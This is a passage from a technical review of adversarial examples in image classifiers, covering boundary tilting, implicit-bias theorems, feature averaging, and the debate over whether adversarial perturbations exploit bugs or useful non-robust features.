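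The gap can disappear for other kinds of data. Suppose every pixel is +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern slightly more than half the time. One image is again enough for a low natural error, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every pixel to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it's robust after a single image. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding layer to a network, the network needed much less data to become robust on MNIST. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

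On CIFAR-10, they found that an adversarially trained network could fit the whole training set even under attack, but its accuracy under attack on test images was only 47%. So adversarial training didn't have enough data there. Ordinary training may fail for a different reason, since nothing in it rewards robustness even on the training images.

The extra data needed for robustness may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary error, measured on unperturbed inputs, and a term for how much predictions change when an attacker perturbs the input, which can be measured on unlabelled images. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models extra data can at first widen the gap in ordinary error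 between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers. That gap measures how much accuracy classifiers lose in exchange for robustness, so it can't be used in place of adversarial error when testing whether too little data caused the vulnerability.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described how a boundary can come very close to the data without causing many errors. In a two-dimensional drawing of the data, the horizontal axis separates class A on the left from class B on the right. The data barely vary along the vertical axis, so all the points lie in a thin horizontal band. The obvious boundary is a vertical line through the middle.

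Rotating that line about its midpoint until it lies almost flat leaves nearly every point on the correct side, because the line still crosses the band in the middle. But the line now runs just above the points of one class and just below the points of the other, so a short vertical push takes a point across it.

Suppose the data are normally distributed along both axes, centred on the pivot, and r is the vertical standard deviation divided by the horizontal one. If the line tilts from an angle α to an angle β away from the vertical, the share of points whose classification changes is

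$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan(r\tan\beta)-\arctan(r\tan\alpha)\right]$$

With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications. For a point on the horizontal axis at distance 1 from the middle, the distance to the boundary drops from 0.99 to 0.16. Tilting further, to 89°, reduces that distance to 0.017 and changes 1.8% of the classifications. In Petersen and Zech's example of data on a line segment, where the vertical variation is zero, tilting changes no classifications.

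Tilting towards the thin direction lowers the natural error if that direction carries a little information about the label. An attacker who exploits this tilt is exploiting a useful non-robust feature. Tilting more than is needed to use that information makes the classifier easier to fool without lowering the natural error, so it is a bug. Tanay and Griffin found that linear SVMs tilted this far when trained with too little regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights), because they overfit the training data along the thin directions. Proper regularisation eliminated the strongest adversarial examples.

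More clean data can straighten the boundary if the data vary even a little in the vertical direction, because a large enough sample will contain points that a badly tilted line gets wrong. If the data don't vary in that direction at all, more data won't help. For example, if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, plain gradient descent never changes the weights attached to it. They keep their random initial values, and an attacker can exploit them by changing that pixel, however large the training set is.

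Tanay and Griffin offered tilting as an alternative to the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, who had blamed linear behaviour in many dimensions. A perturbation's effect on a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the L2 size of the perturbation needed to fool a linear SVM on 99% of them rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, and the perturbations looked just as visible as before. They also trained a linear SVM to tell images with a black right half from images with a white right half, where the left half was random noise. Fooling it required repainting the right half, which changes the true class. So linearity and high dimension are not sufficient by themselves to cause vulnerability, although the ordinary networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained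 on enlarged digits did become more vulnerable.

### A theorem about gradient descent

When training has too few samples or too little regularisation, more can be added. But Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that training can end in a vulnerable network even when it has plenty of correctly labelled data and a robust network of the same size exists. "Implicit bias" is a training method's tendency to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the training data.

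The data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a centre μ_j of length √d and belongs entirely to one of two classes, y_j = +1 or −1. To draw an example, pick a cluster at random and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 to every coordinate of its centre. The centres have to be nearly at right angles to one another, and there can't be too many of them:

$$k\left(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d+1\right)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d+1}{10}$$

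The classifier is the sign of the output of a two-layer network with m hidden neurons, where m can be any number:

$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. It makes a neuron output zero unless its input is positive. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on one of two standard losses. Earlier work had shown where such training leads. Once the loss on the n training examples falls below 1/n, the weights θ (all the v's, w's and b's together) converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

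$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge1\text{ for every training example}$$

Roughly speaking, training favours small weights that still put every training example clearly on the correct side.

Now suppose that n is at least k(ln d)² and that each class contains at least a share c of the clusters. There is also an upper limit on n, but it grows faster than any power of d. Then, if d is large enough, the following holds with high probability:

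- The trained network has a natural error close to zero.
- There is a single vector z, a multiple of the sum of all the y_jμ_j, whose length is at most of the order of √(d/(c²k)). Subtracting yz from an input of class y changes the network's answer for nearly every input.
- For every width of at least k neurons, there is a network of the same form that also has a natural error close to zero, but needs a perturbation longer than √d/8 before its answer changes.

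If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, the trained network is therefore easier to fool than the alternative by a factor that grows like √k. Making the network wider does not help, because the result holds for every width m.

An example shows where the factor comes from. The data has 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with almost no noise. The cluster centres are exactly at right angles to each other, and each has length 100. The robust network has one neuron for each cluster, with a bias of −2 and weights 4μ_j/d, where μ_j is the cluster's centre and d is the number of dimensions. A neuron receives 4 − 2 = 2 at its own cluster's centre and −2 at every other centre, where it outputs zero. Only one neuron is active on any given input, and an attacker has to move the input about 50 units to turn that neuron off.

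A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the y_jμ_j, divided by d, also gets every centre right, with a score of +1 or −1. However, it responds to all 100 directions at once. If the attacker moves the input 1 unit along each direction, each move changes the score by 0.01, and together they bring it to zero. The perturbation's total length is √100, or 10 units. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU networks, although they aren't linear, are sensitive to all the cluster directions in the same way.

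A rough calculation suggests why training leads to this arrangement. If we ignore the biases and scale each network so that it outputs +1 or −1 at the cluster centres, the smallest value of ½‖θ‖² is 1 for a network with a separate neuron for each cluster. It is about 0.14 for a network with two neurons, each aligned with the sum of one class's centres. Sharing a neuron among 50 clusters therefore requires a much smaller weight norm than giving each cluster its own, and the objective includes no penalty for the loss of robustness.

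More clean data would not change this. Without noise, the data consist of only k distinct points, so once each has appeared in the training set, further samples only repeat existing constraints. With noise, the theorem doesn't cover unlimited data, because it sets an upper limit on n. Frei and colleagues explain that with exponentially many samples, some clusters would contain examples of both classes, which amounts to label noise.

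The theorem is about very high dimensions. Ten clusters with σ = 1 satisfy the condition on the centres only if d is at least about 51 million. With much less noise (σ = 1/√d) and centres exactly at right angles, nine clusters can satisfy it in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph. It isn't known whether photographs form clusters of this kind.

Whether this vulnerability is a bug is also debatable. The same vector z fools every network that gradient flow could reach, and the direction of z predicts the label almost perfectly on natural data. By that standard, the attack reverses a useful non-robust feature. However, as on the concentric spheres, a network could ignore the feature and be just as accurate. The training method makes the network rely on it.

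### Averaged features

Later work traced the problem to individual neurons. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that if training starts from very small weights, every active neuron in such a ReLU network ends up pointing in the average direction of one class's cluster centres. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of this conjecture for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. Their proof fixes the output weights, assumes that the centres are exactly at right angles to each other, and needs d to grow at least as fast as k^10. The pattern also appeared in their simulation with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, which is far outside those conditions.

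Every cluster in the positive class pulls a positive neuron's weights towards its own centre, so the weights settle on an average of all the centres. Once the neuron responds to the whole class, training on the class labels doesn't push it to distinguish one cluster from another.

Min and Vidal showed that a different activation function could prevent this. They multiplied a neuron's usual response by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A neuron that points at the average of 50 perpendicular centres has a cosine of 1/√50 with each of them, so multiplying by the squared cosine cuts its response by a factor of 50, while a neuron that points straight at one centre keeps its full response to that centre. With 100 clusters whose centres have length 1, a perturbation with an L2 length of about 0.1 can fool the averaging classifier, while the classifier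 with a separate direction for each cluster withstands perturbations of up to almost 0.71. They proved these distances for the two idealised classifiers, but their claim that training with the new activation finds the robust one is a conjecture supported by simulations. If it's right, whether gradient descent is biased towards vulnerable networks depends on the architecture.

Li and colleagues kept the same activation but changed the labels. They trained a network to identify the cluster that each example came from, then merged the clusters back into two classes. Gradient descent now aligned each neuron with a single cluster, and the merged classifier withstood perturbations of the order of √d, the best possible. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that identifies the clusters correctly but is about as vulnerable as the averaging one, so finer labels don't guarantee robustness. Gradient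 descent finds the robust solution with these labels because of its bias.

They also tried this on real images, dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. ResNet18s trained on the ten original labels, with their outputs merged into the two groups afterwards, were more accurate under PGD attacks than ResNet18s trained directly on the two group labels.

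The bias still matters in adversarial training, where the training includes attacks. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) found in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that the choice of optimisation algorithm or architecture can significantly affect how robust the resulting model is.

### Simple boundaries and finer labels

Sanyal and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that networks learn boundaries too simple to be robust. One of their theorems uses discs centred on points of a square grid. A disc's class depends on whether the sum of its centre's coordinates is even or odd, so the classes form a chequerboard over the whole grid. The data, however, occupy only a few of the discs, chosen so that a straight line can separate the classes.

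For instance, let one class occupy discs of radius 0.3 centred at (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and so on, and let the other occupy discs of the same size centred at (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and so on. The two diagonal rows are so close together that even the best straight line passes within about 0.05 of every disc, while the chequerboard boundary stays 0.2 away from all of them. An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.1 can push about 3.6% of the data across the straight line and none of it across the chequerboard boundary.

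The theorem covers a family of such distributions. As the sample grows, the natural error of linear classifiers that fit the training data goes to zero, but their adversarial error never falls below 0.05%. Classifiers based on the even-or-odd rule reach zero on both after a small number of samples. Because 0.05% is tiny, the theorem shows that the effect exists but not that it is large. Sanyal and colleagues argue that the robust boundary only looks more complex, since the even-or-odd classifiers are no more complex than the linear ones by a standard statistical measure (the VC dimension).

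They then gave every disc its own class, trained a network, and merged the classes afterwards. The network had to separate discs that previously shared a class, and its final boundary was farther from the data than the boundary of a network trained on two classes. Adversarial training produced a boundary that was farther still.

CIFAR-100 allows the same experiment on photographs, because each image has a fine label and a coarse label that covers several fine classes. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet50 on the fine labels and added up its scores within each coarse class. They trained another on the coarse labels. The network trained on fine labels had a lower adversarial error on the coarse classes at every perturbation budget they tested.

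This agrees with the results of Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and with what feature averaging would predict, but it doesn't prove that averaging was the cause. Fine labels also contain more information than coarse ones, so they might help in the same way as a larger dataset. Repeating the comparison with more and more images would help separate the two explanations, because an advantage from extra information should shrink as the data grow, while one from preventing averaging should persist.

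### Reading the test on a finite dataset

Nobody can train on unlimited data, so in practice the test is to measure how adversarial error changes over the available sample sizes, which can mislead. The quadratic network on the concentric spheres and Richardson and Weiss's networks on synthetic faces were all still vulnerable after a million training examples, but only the quadratic network's vulnerability is known to have come from a shortage of data. A flat error curve is good evidence against overfitting only if the sample sizes span a wide range and there is some reason, such as a theorem, to expect the curve to stay flat beyond that range.

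A vulnerability that survives can still come from a bug, as with an attack through the unused black pixel, or from a useful feature, as with an attack through the faint coordinate in World 2. Telling the two cases apart requires a different experiment, which checks whether the perturbations contain patterns that predict the label on ordinary images.

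## Experiments that separate bugs from useful features

Before anyone ran that kind of experiment, the argument against overfitting relied on transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this happens even between models with different architectures or separate training sets, and that the models often agree on the wrong class. They argued that overfitting can't readily explain this, because models that overfit in different ways should make different mistakes.

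### What transfer can show

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a neural network on MNIST and ran two simpler classifiers on the resulting images to measure how often they made the same mistakes as the network. When the network and a linear classifier both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which judges an image by its distance from learned centres, the figure was 54.3%. With nine wrong digits to choose from, agreement by chance would be about 11%.

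They also trained twelve networks with different random seeds and combined them into an ensemble. An attack designed against all twelve, with an L∞ budget of 0.25, gave the ensemble an error rate of 91.1%. An attack designed against just one network still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, so the attack hardly depended on the quirks of a single network.

Their explanation was that all these networks behave much like the linear classifier that the same data would produce. A later test contradicts the strict form of this idea. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If local linearity causes adversarial examples, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many regions between the two, and more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.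 However, a network can respond in roughly the same way across many regions, so the test doesn't rule out a looser version of the explanation.

Different models may overfit to the same accidents, although the argument against overfitting assumes they don't. The linear classifier for black and white squares that memorised 100 wrong labels is an example. Two copies trained on the same images have the same weights, so every attack on one works on the other, even though nearly all of the attack's effect comes from memorised noise. If the second classifier has its own training set, its memorised patterns are unrelated to the first one's. The shift of 0.007 per pixel value that changes the first classifier's score by 1 then typically changes the second's by only about 0.02.

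Transfer between models with separate training sets is much better evidence against overfitting than transfer between models that share one. But even with separate training sets, transfer doesn't show that the attack uses a useful feature. Networks trained by the same method can share a bias that makes them all sensitive to the same useless direction, and attacks along that direction will also transfer.

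### Training on mislabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues tested more directly whether perturbations contain patterns that predict the label:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original training set.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the shifted version, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
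3. Use PGD to perturb the image so that the classifier assigns it to the target class. On CIFAR-10 the budget was an L2 length of 0.5, or about 2/255 per pixel value if spread evenly.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person it looks like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new classifier on unmodified test images with their true labels.

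The table gives the accuracy in the last step. Guessing would achieve 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The earlier example of World 1 and World 2, with a visible coordinate x₁ and a faint coordinate x₂, shows why this experiment should fail if adversarial examples come purely from overfitting. With two classes, shifting the labels means reversing them. The attack moves x₂ by 0.1 towards the wrong class, and after relabelling, the sign of x₂ matches the new label on every image in both worlds. A new classifier that learns this rule fits its training set perfectly. On unmodified images, it is right 95% of the time in World 2 but only 50%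 of the time in World 1, where x₂ is noise.

The new classifier could also learn from x₁, which still reflects the original class. It would then learn the reverse of the correct rule and classify only 10% of unmodified images correctly. Similarly, a network could fit the shifted CIFAR-10 labels by learning to call anything that looks like a cat a "deer". To measure how much this happened, Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels too. The network matched 16.2% of the shifted labels and 43.7% of the true ones, so it had relied more on the imperceptible changes than on the visible content of the images.

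When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. The new network matched 65.5% of the shifted labels and only 5.8% of the true ones. Small perturbations barely change a robust network's predictions, so these added little that the new network could learn from.

Patterns that hold only in the standard test set can't explain the result either. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to imitate the CIFAR-10 test set, the networks trained on shifted labels were right 44% of the time, and those trained on random labels were right 55% of the time.

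Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment also works in reverse, because the names of the classes are arbitrary. An attacker could perturb the training images by the same small amounts while leaving every label correct. The resulting classifier should give shifted answers 43.7% of the time, such as calling cats "birds" and dogs "deer".

### Removing non-robust features from the training data

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without useful non-robust features. For each training image, they recorded the activations of an adversarially trained network in the last layer before the output. They then took a different, randomly chosen image and changed it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the result the first image's label. Patterns that the robust network uses are therefore still related to the label, while any other pattern comes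 from the random starting image and should be unrelated to the label.

Ordinary training on this "robustified" set produced a partly robust network. The control used the same procedure with the activations of an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Unmodified images | L2 attack, 0.25 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
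| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

This procedure should make no difference in World 1, because the faint coordinate is already unrelated to the label and there is nothing to remove. A training method that gave the coordinate too much weight before would do so again. The gain in robustness therefore supports the feature explanation. Engstrom and colleagues also took this gain as evidence that no single part of ordinary training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, makes vulnerability inevitable regardless of the data.

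But the gain is partial and depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, to test networks trained on robustified images. With an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 18.93%, not far below the original figure. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows an L2 change of up to 0.87, accuracy was about 12% in one set-up and 3.5% in another. They concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

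Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 2.0% after ordinary training on robustified images and 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, which would explain the gap without bugs. This is plausible because gradient descent on the starting image isn't guaranteed to remove every pattern the robust network ignores.

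### An attack that avoids useful features

The relabelling experiment shows that PGD perturbations contain patterns that predict the label, but not that these patterns fooled the first classifier. Nakkiran gave the example of perturbing a picture of a dog so that a classifier calls it a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer. A new network could learn from the added blue even if the first classifier's mistake came mostly from some other, meaningless part of the perturbation.

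He therefore looked for perturbations that contain only the meaningless part. He trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, f, and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random initialisations. For an image of true class y and a target class t, his attack searches within the budget for an x′ that minimises

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

The first term is small when f outputs t, and the second is small when the other ten networks still output y. The attack can therefore succeed only by exploiting a weakness of f that the others don't share.

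He then measured how often each attack made f predict t, and how often the same image made a newly trained ResNet18 outside the ten predict t.

| Budget | Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Finally, he repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels, using each kind of perturbation. The next table gives the new network's accuracy on unmodified test images, measured against the true labels and against the shifted labels.

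| Budget | Attack | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The networks trained on his examples do worse than guessing on the true labels because they learned from the visible content and so give shifted answers. They learned almost nothing about the true classes from the perturbations that fooled f. So nearly every natural photograph has an adversarial example that looks like a pure bug.

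A weakness of this test is that the second term of the loss not only removes patterns of the target class but also rewards any change that makes the image look more like its true class to the other ten networks. A network trained on shifted labels can use those strengthened patterns to learn the shifted rule, which makes it even less likely to learn anything else. Random labels would avoid this problem, because knowing the true class would not help the network fit them.

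It is also unclear whether these bugs come from overfitting. All eleven networks were trained on the same images. If they had all memorised the same accidental pattern in them in the same way, an attack on one network that used this pattern would also fool the other ten, which Nakkiran's loss discourages. The bugs he found must therefore differ between training runs. Overfitting could still cause them if each run fits the same accidental pattern differently, but so could random leftovers from initialisation, such as the weights attached to a pixel that is always black.

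Transfer and relabelling therefore test for different things, and the possible causes predict different combinations of results:

| Cause of the vulnerability | Transfers, same training set | Transfers, separate training sets | Perturbations teach the true classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of one training run | No | No | No |
| Accident of the training sample | Possibly | No | No |
| Shared bias towards a useless direction | Yes | Yes | No |
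| Useful non-robust feature | Yes, if both models learn it | Yes, if both models learn it | Yes |

### The reply

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that Nakkiran had found bugs in a realistic setting. They thought his results strengthened the evidence for a link between transfer and useful features, because a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had already looked for this link by training five architectures on their shifted-label images. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. When Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's examples to the same graph, the new point fell on the trendline. But five architectures are few, and one that learns CIFAR-10 better in general might score higher on both measures.

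They also answered the worry that PGD adds useful patterns only as a side effect. If the patterns were that faint, they argued, a network trained on shifted labels should mostly learn from the visible content. In their experiment, the network instead learned more from the added patterns, matching 43.7% of the true labels and 16.2% of the shifted ones. But not all of Nakkiran's PGD results fit this. With his L∞ attack, the new network matched more of the shifted labels (40.4%) than of the true ones (23.7%). He used a smaller network, allowed larger perturbations and ran ten PGD steps instead of 100, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They suggest that the preference for imperceptible patterns depends on the set-up.

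Even so, many of the PGD examples did not depend on f's individual quirks. With the L∞ budget, 52.1% of them made a fresh network give the same wrong answer, and with the L2 budget 82.5% did. Nakkiran's result shows that an attacker can succeed without useful features at these budgets, but removing f's quirks would not stop the PGD examples that transferred.

### Bugs at small budgets

If an image has both kinds of adversarial example, it matters which kind an attack reaches first as the budget grows. Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four further copies of each attacked network from different random seeds. They averaged the copies' outputs into a single prediction f̃ and calculated, for an image x and its adversarial version x′,

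$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\right)}{\rho}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The denominator ρ is the average distance between natural images of the original class and natural images of the class the attack produced. A value of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' prediction as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other class would. A value near 0 means the perturbation barely changed their prediction, so the adversarial example is a bug of the attacked network.

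At small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were bugs, but above a certain budget, most relied on features. Nakkiran's conclusion that PGD mostly finds features therefore holds for budgets like the ones he used, but not for the smallest perturbations that succeed. In adversarially trained networks, the attack needed a much larger budget to manipulate features enough (32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN). These networks were also better protected against bugs at small budgets. Adversarial training seems to reduce both problems, which is another reason we can't tell from its success which one was the main cause.

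Crawford and colleagues also found that adversarial examples based on bugs usually stop working when the image is transformed. They took adversarial examples with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. The network still gave ordinary PGD examples the wrong target label 95.1% of the time. It did so for only 3.9% of examples made with Nakkiran's method, and returned to the correct label for 85.7% of them. A network trained with these changes should learn patterns that survive them, so the difference supports the view that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

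The method can't find every bug, because the copies have the same training data as the attacked network. If all five networks memorised the same accidental pattern, the measure would count it as a feature. The paper says that most adversarial examples probably lie between the two extremes, and warns that the measure may not work where performance varies a lot between training runs.

### Visible patterns that leak into the perturbations

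In the random-label experiment, a new classifier can learn from robust features, a flaw that the shifted version avoids. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Before the attack, the random labels are unrelated to this feature. But an attack towards "cat" raises the feature by 0.1 and an attack towards "dog" lowers it by 0.1, so afterwards it is slightly correlated with the new labels, and the classifier can learn it from that correlation.

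For a linear classifier we can calculate how far this leakage goes. Suppose the classifier has weights w and the attacker has an L2 budget of ε. The strongest attack towards target t, where t is +1 or −1, adds εtw/‖w‖ to the image. Now train a new classifier by multiplying each perturbed image by its label and taking the average, as in the earlier example with one training image:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i x_i'=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i x_i+\varepsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

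The labels are random, so the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the number of images n grows. The rest points in the same direction as w, so the new classifier is a copy of the old one, including its bugs and its useful features.

In World 1, the new classifier therefore gets 90% of unmodified images right, just like the old one. All of this accuracy comes from x₁, even though almost all of each perturbation is in x₂. So the random-label experiment can succeed even in World 1.

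Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. He took ten linear features from a robust linear model and trained a new linear classifier on only those features, using the perturbed images with random labels. It correctly classified 23.5% of unmodified test images. Guessing gives 10%, and the full network of Ilyas and colleagues reached 63.3%, so leakage accounts for at least a quarter of the network's advantage over guessing. Goh called this a weak lower bound, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more. With shifted labels, the same method gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the network's 43.7% accuracy in the shifted version.

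Results from the robust network that Ilyas and colleagues used as a control support the same conclusion. Perturbations made with it gave a new network 25.2% accuracy with random labels, close to Goh's figure, and 5.8% with shifted labels. The shifted-label version is therefore more reliable, even though it gives lower accuracy.

Another theoretical result also gives reason for caution about simple models. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on normally distributed data, a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong adversary has perturbed the training data so much that nearly all of it is effectively mislabelled. The paper adds that this result does not carry over to CIFAR-10. Linear calculations can reveal a loophole in an experiment, but not how much a real network relies on it.

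### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, then used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet18 trained on these unmodified images with the first model's wrong labels reached 49.7% on the original test set, compared with 43.7% in the shifted-label experiment.

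Wallace's explanation was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to behave similarly. A model's wrong answers contain information about how it classifies images. In a more extreme test, he trained a network on MNIST digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

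He also tested data in which no feature predicts the label of a new point. He placed 32 random points in a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network until it fitted them all. He then trained a new network only on adversarial examples for the first, using their wrong labels. Its predictions matched the random labels of 23 of the 32 original points, so a second network can pick up what the first one memorised.

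But the first network had memorised those 32 points. On new points with random labels, neither network could do better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs that neither network had trained on, where a network that had copied only overfitting would fail. Distillation explains how information gets from one network to the other, but the new network is accurate on those photographs only if some of that information is useful.

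Engstrom and colleagues replied that a partly trained model may associate green backgrounds with frogs. A horse on grass labelled "frog" then teaches the next model the same association, which is right often enough to help. They considered this a transfer of features, as they had hypothesized. They also noted that the method works between different architectures, so the new network can't simply be recovering the old one's weights.

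A harder version of the objection is that a model's answers on any large set of images might be enough to reconstruct the whole classifier. The new network's accuracy would then come partly from the old one's robust features, as in the linear calculation, and would be little evidence about the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues replied that Nakkiran's examples also carry the attacked network's labels, yet training on them didn't reconstruct that network. This reply isn't conclusive, because Nakkiran's loss also strengthened patterns of the true class, which gave the new network an easier rule to learn. The shifted-label result is again the better defence, because every robust pattern in that training set has the wrong label, so a network that learned from those patterns would do worse than guessing on the test set.

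### Patterns that other training methods ignore

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They used the control images of Ilyas and colleagues, in which an ordinary network's features match the label but the visible content does not, and they also built robustified images. They trained networks on each set by four methods. One was supervised learning, which uses the labels. The other three first learn from images alone:

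- contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image
- diffusion, which learns to remove noise from an image

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on ordinary images.

On CIFAR-10, robustified images preserved at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy with every method, while non-robust images preserved only 31% with the worst method and 43% with contrastive learning. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where non-robust images preserved 64.5% with supervised learning but 14.1% with diffusion.

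Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture that had learned by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of learning and are not "real" features.

That contradicts Ilyas and colleagues only if a useful feature must do more than predict the label on new data. Their definition requires nothing more, and the supervised results still meet it. A method that learns from images without labels may leave out a faint pattern that predicts the label, because the visible content varies much more. Engstrom and colleagues had also said that the data can contain useful non-robust features that some models don't learn.

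The finding limits what transfer can show, because if attacks transfer mainly between models with the same training objective, part of the agreement that Goodfellow and colleagues reported may come from that objective. But Li and colleagues didn't test the shifted-label images, so their results don't explain why a network trained on those images classifies 43.7% of unmodified photographs correctly.

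### Replications since 2025

Crawford and colleagues repeated the main experiments of both sides and got the same results. Networks trained on PGD examples learned to classify unmodified images, with both random and shifted labels, but networks trained on examples made with Nakkiran's method did not.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, extended the random-label experiment to five sets of medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound and tissue samples. They used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and reported balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The new networks did much better than guessing on all five sets. They reached 59.24% on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Goh's objection applies here too. Random labels allow robust features to leak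 into the perturbations, so the figures probably overstate how much the non-robust features contribute.

Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. On unmodified tissue samples, the ordinary network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%, as we would expect in World 2 if adversarial training removes useful features. Part of the gap could also arise because adversarial training leaves some rare but correctly labelled images unfitted. When they altered the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the adversarially trained network did better, scoring 45.78% against 24.89%. The non-robust features seem to predict the label only when the images keep the fine detail of the training set. These features are real patterns by the definition used here, but on images from a different hospital's scanner they might be no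 more reliable than a bug.

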